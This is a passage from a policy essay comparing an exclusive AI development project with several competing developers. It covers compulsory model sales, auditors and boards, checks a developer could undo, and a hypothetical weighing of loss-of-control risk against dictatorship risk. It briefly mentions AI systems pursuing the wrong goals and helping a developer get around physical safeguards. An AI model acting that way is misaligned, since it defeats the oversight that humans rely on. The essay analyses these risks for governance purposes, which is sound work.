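Some remedies would keep training in one organisation but let others deploy the models. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that the project could do only the basic training and safety testing, then let many companies adapt near-frontier models and compete to sell them. Customers would get lower prices and more variety. But the companies would still depend on one supplier, which could cut them off or keep a much better model for itself. They might also compete by weakening safeguards against misuse, much as New York garages competed by passing polluting cars in emissions tests.

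The two researchers propose a stricter rule for a leading developer with competitors, which would require the leader to sell them models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better methods) used for its best model. If each year training runs grow fivefold and methods become three times as efficient, a tenfold difference equals about ten months of progress. The rule would limit the leader's advantage, but if one developer had exclusive control, it would also give the excluded companies a good starting point for secret research.

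Cotra would go further and require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that no developer could build up a hidden advantage. But this rule would be hard to combine with caution, because it would have forbidden Anthropic from temporarily restricting Claude Mythos Preview. She also proposes training models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing this. This approach would be safer with an independent legislature than with a government that could rewrite the law to suit its own AI project.

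Both proposals need outside auditors. If most company researchers had joined the project, Hastings-Woodhouse would look for experts in government testing centres and independent groups such as METR. She also suggests a special inspector general, an internal watchdog like those in American agencies, and a board appointed in much the same way as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 and a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that June, so an auditor of a presidential AI project would need stronger protection than those officials had.

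### Checks that the developer could undo

Hadshar and Davidson think a sole developer would sell access, admit auditors and obey its board only because a policy required it, which would make all such safeguards "easier to go back on". A company with competitors can lose customers if it treats them badly, whatever its managers intend. Hadshar and Davidson had not seen a plan that seemed nearly robust enough to stop the project from ignoring the rules once it had become very powerful.

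Defenders of exclusivity can reply that competition also depends on policy. Governments enforce antitrust law, and could stop enforcing it or take over three companies almost as easily as one. The companies could also collude. A constitution is also only a set of rules, yet many governments with armies obey theirs, partly because officials expect one another to do so. Dividing keys among several holders and placing data centres in other countries would add physical obstacles to breaking the rules.

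The comparison with governments is only partly reassuring. Constitutions survive because a leader who breaks one needs the cooperation of soldiers, judges and clerks, whom AI might replace. Physical obstacles do not depend on such cooperation in the same way, so they are probably the more useful part of the reply, but they would have to be in place before the developer had systems that could help it get around them.

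Power may also become concentrated without a sole developer. Training a frontier model is very expensive but serving another customer costs little, so Abecassis and colleagues see a tendency towards natural monopoly, in which one large supplier can undercut all others. Since the United States already has three-quarters of the computing power, a foreign government may see little difference between three American companies and one. Hadshar and Davidson accept that a merger would do less additional harm if power was going to concentrate anyway. But they think concentration is avoidable, because outside oversight or compulsory sales could keep a leader from getting far ahead of its rivals.

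### Which danger is larger

Even a serious risk of dictatorship might be worth accepting if exclusivity greatly reduced the chance of humanity losing control of AI. Suppose, hypothetically, that with several developers the chance of losing control is 9 percent and the chance of a permanent seizure of power is 2 percent. A sole developer lowers the first to 6 percent and raises the second to 7 percent. If both outcomes are equally bad, exclusivity is a mistake, because it removes 3 percentage points of risk and adds 5. But if the chance of losing control starts at 45 percent and falls by the same proportion, to 30 percent, exclusivity is the better choice, because it removes 15 points and still adds only 5.

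People also disagree about how bad the outcomes are. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is half as bad as losing control to AI would count the added 5 points as 2.5 and narrowly favour exclusivity even in the first case. Someone who expects the dictator to abandon safety would count those points as more than 5.

Hadshar and Davidson oppose a merger partly because they put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10 percent, lower than many in the field do. They acknowledge that a higher estimate could change their conclusion, but they also doubt that a merger would reduce the danger much. In Gan's high-risk scenario, however, replacing two labs with one patient lab that has no foreign rival lowers the risk by 47 percentage points, which would outweigh a large increase in the chance of a coup.

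According to Cotra, keeping several companies evenly matched would prevent any of them from becoming too powerful, but the closer race would leave each less time to make its systems controllable. She therefore looks for rules that limit the leading company's power without requiring the others to catch up.

Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between good and bad versions of a single project, or of a field with several companies, matters more than the number of developers. A single project could answer to strong courts and auditors or to a ruler's friends, and several companies could face effective or useless rules. They add that if one good version is achievable, the other probably is too, because both depend heavily on the American government doing its job well. A government that could not regulate several companies would be a poor choice to run a single project.
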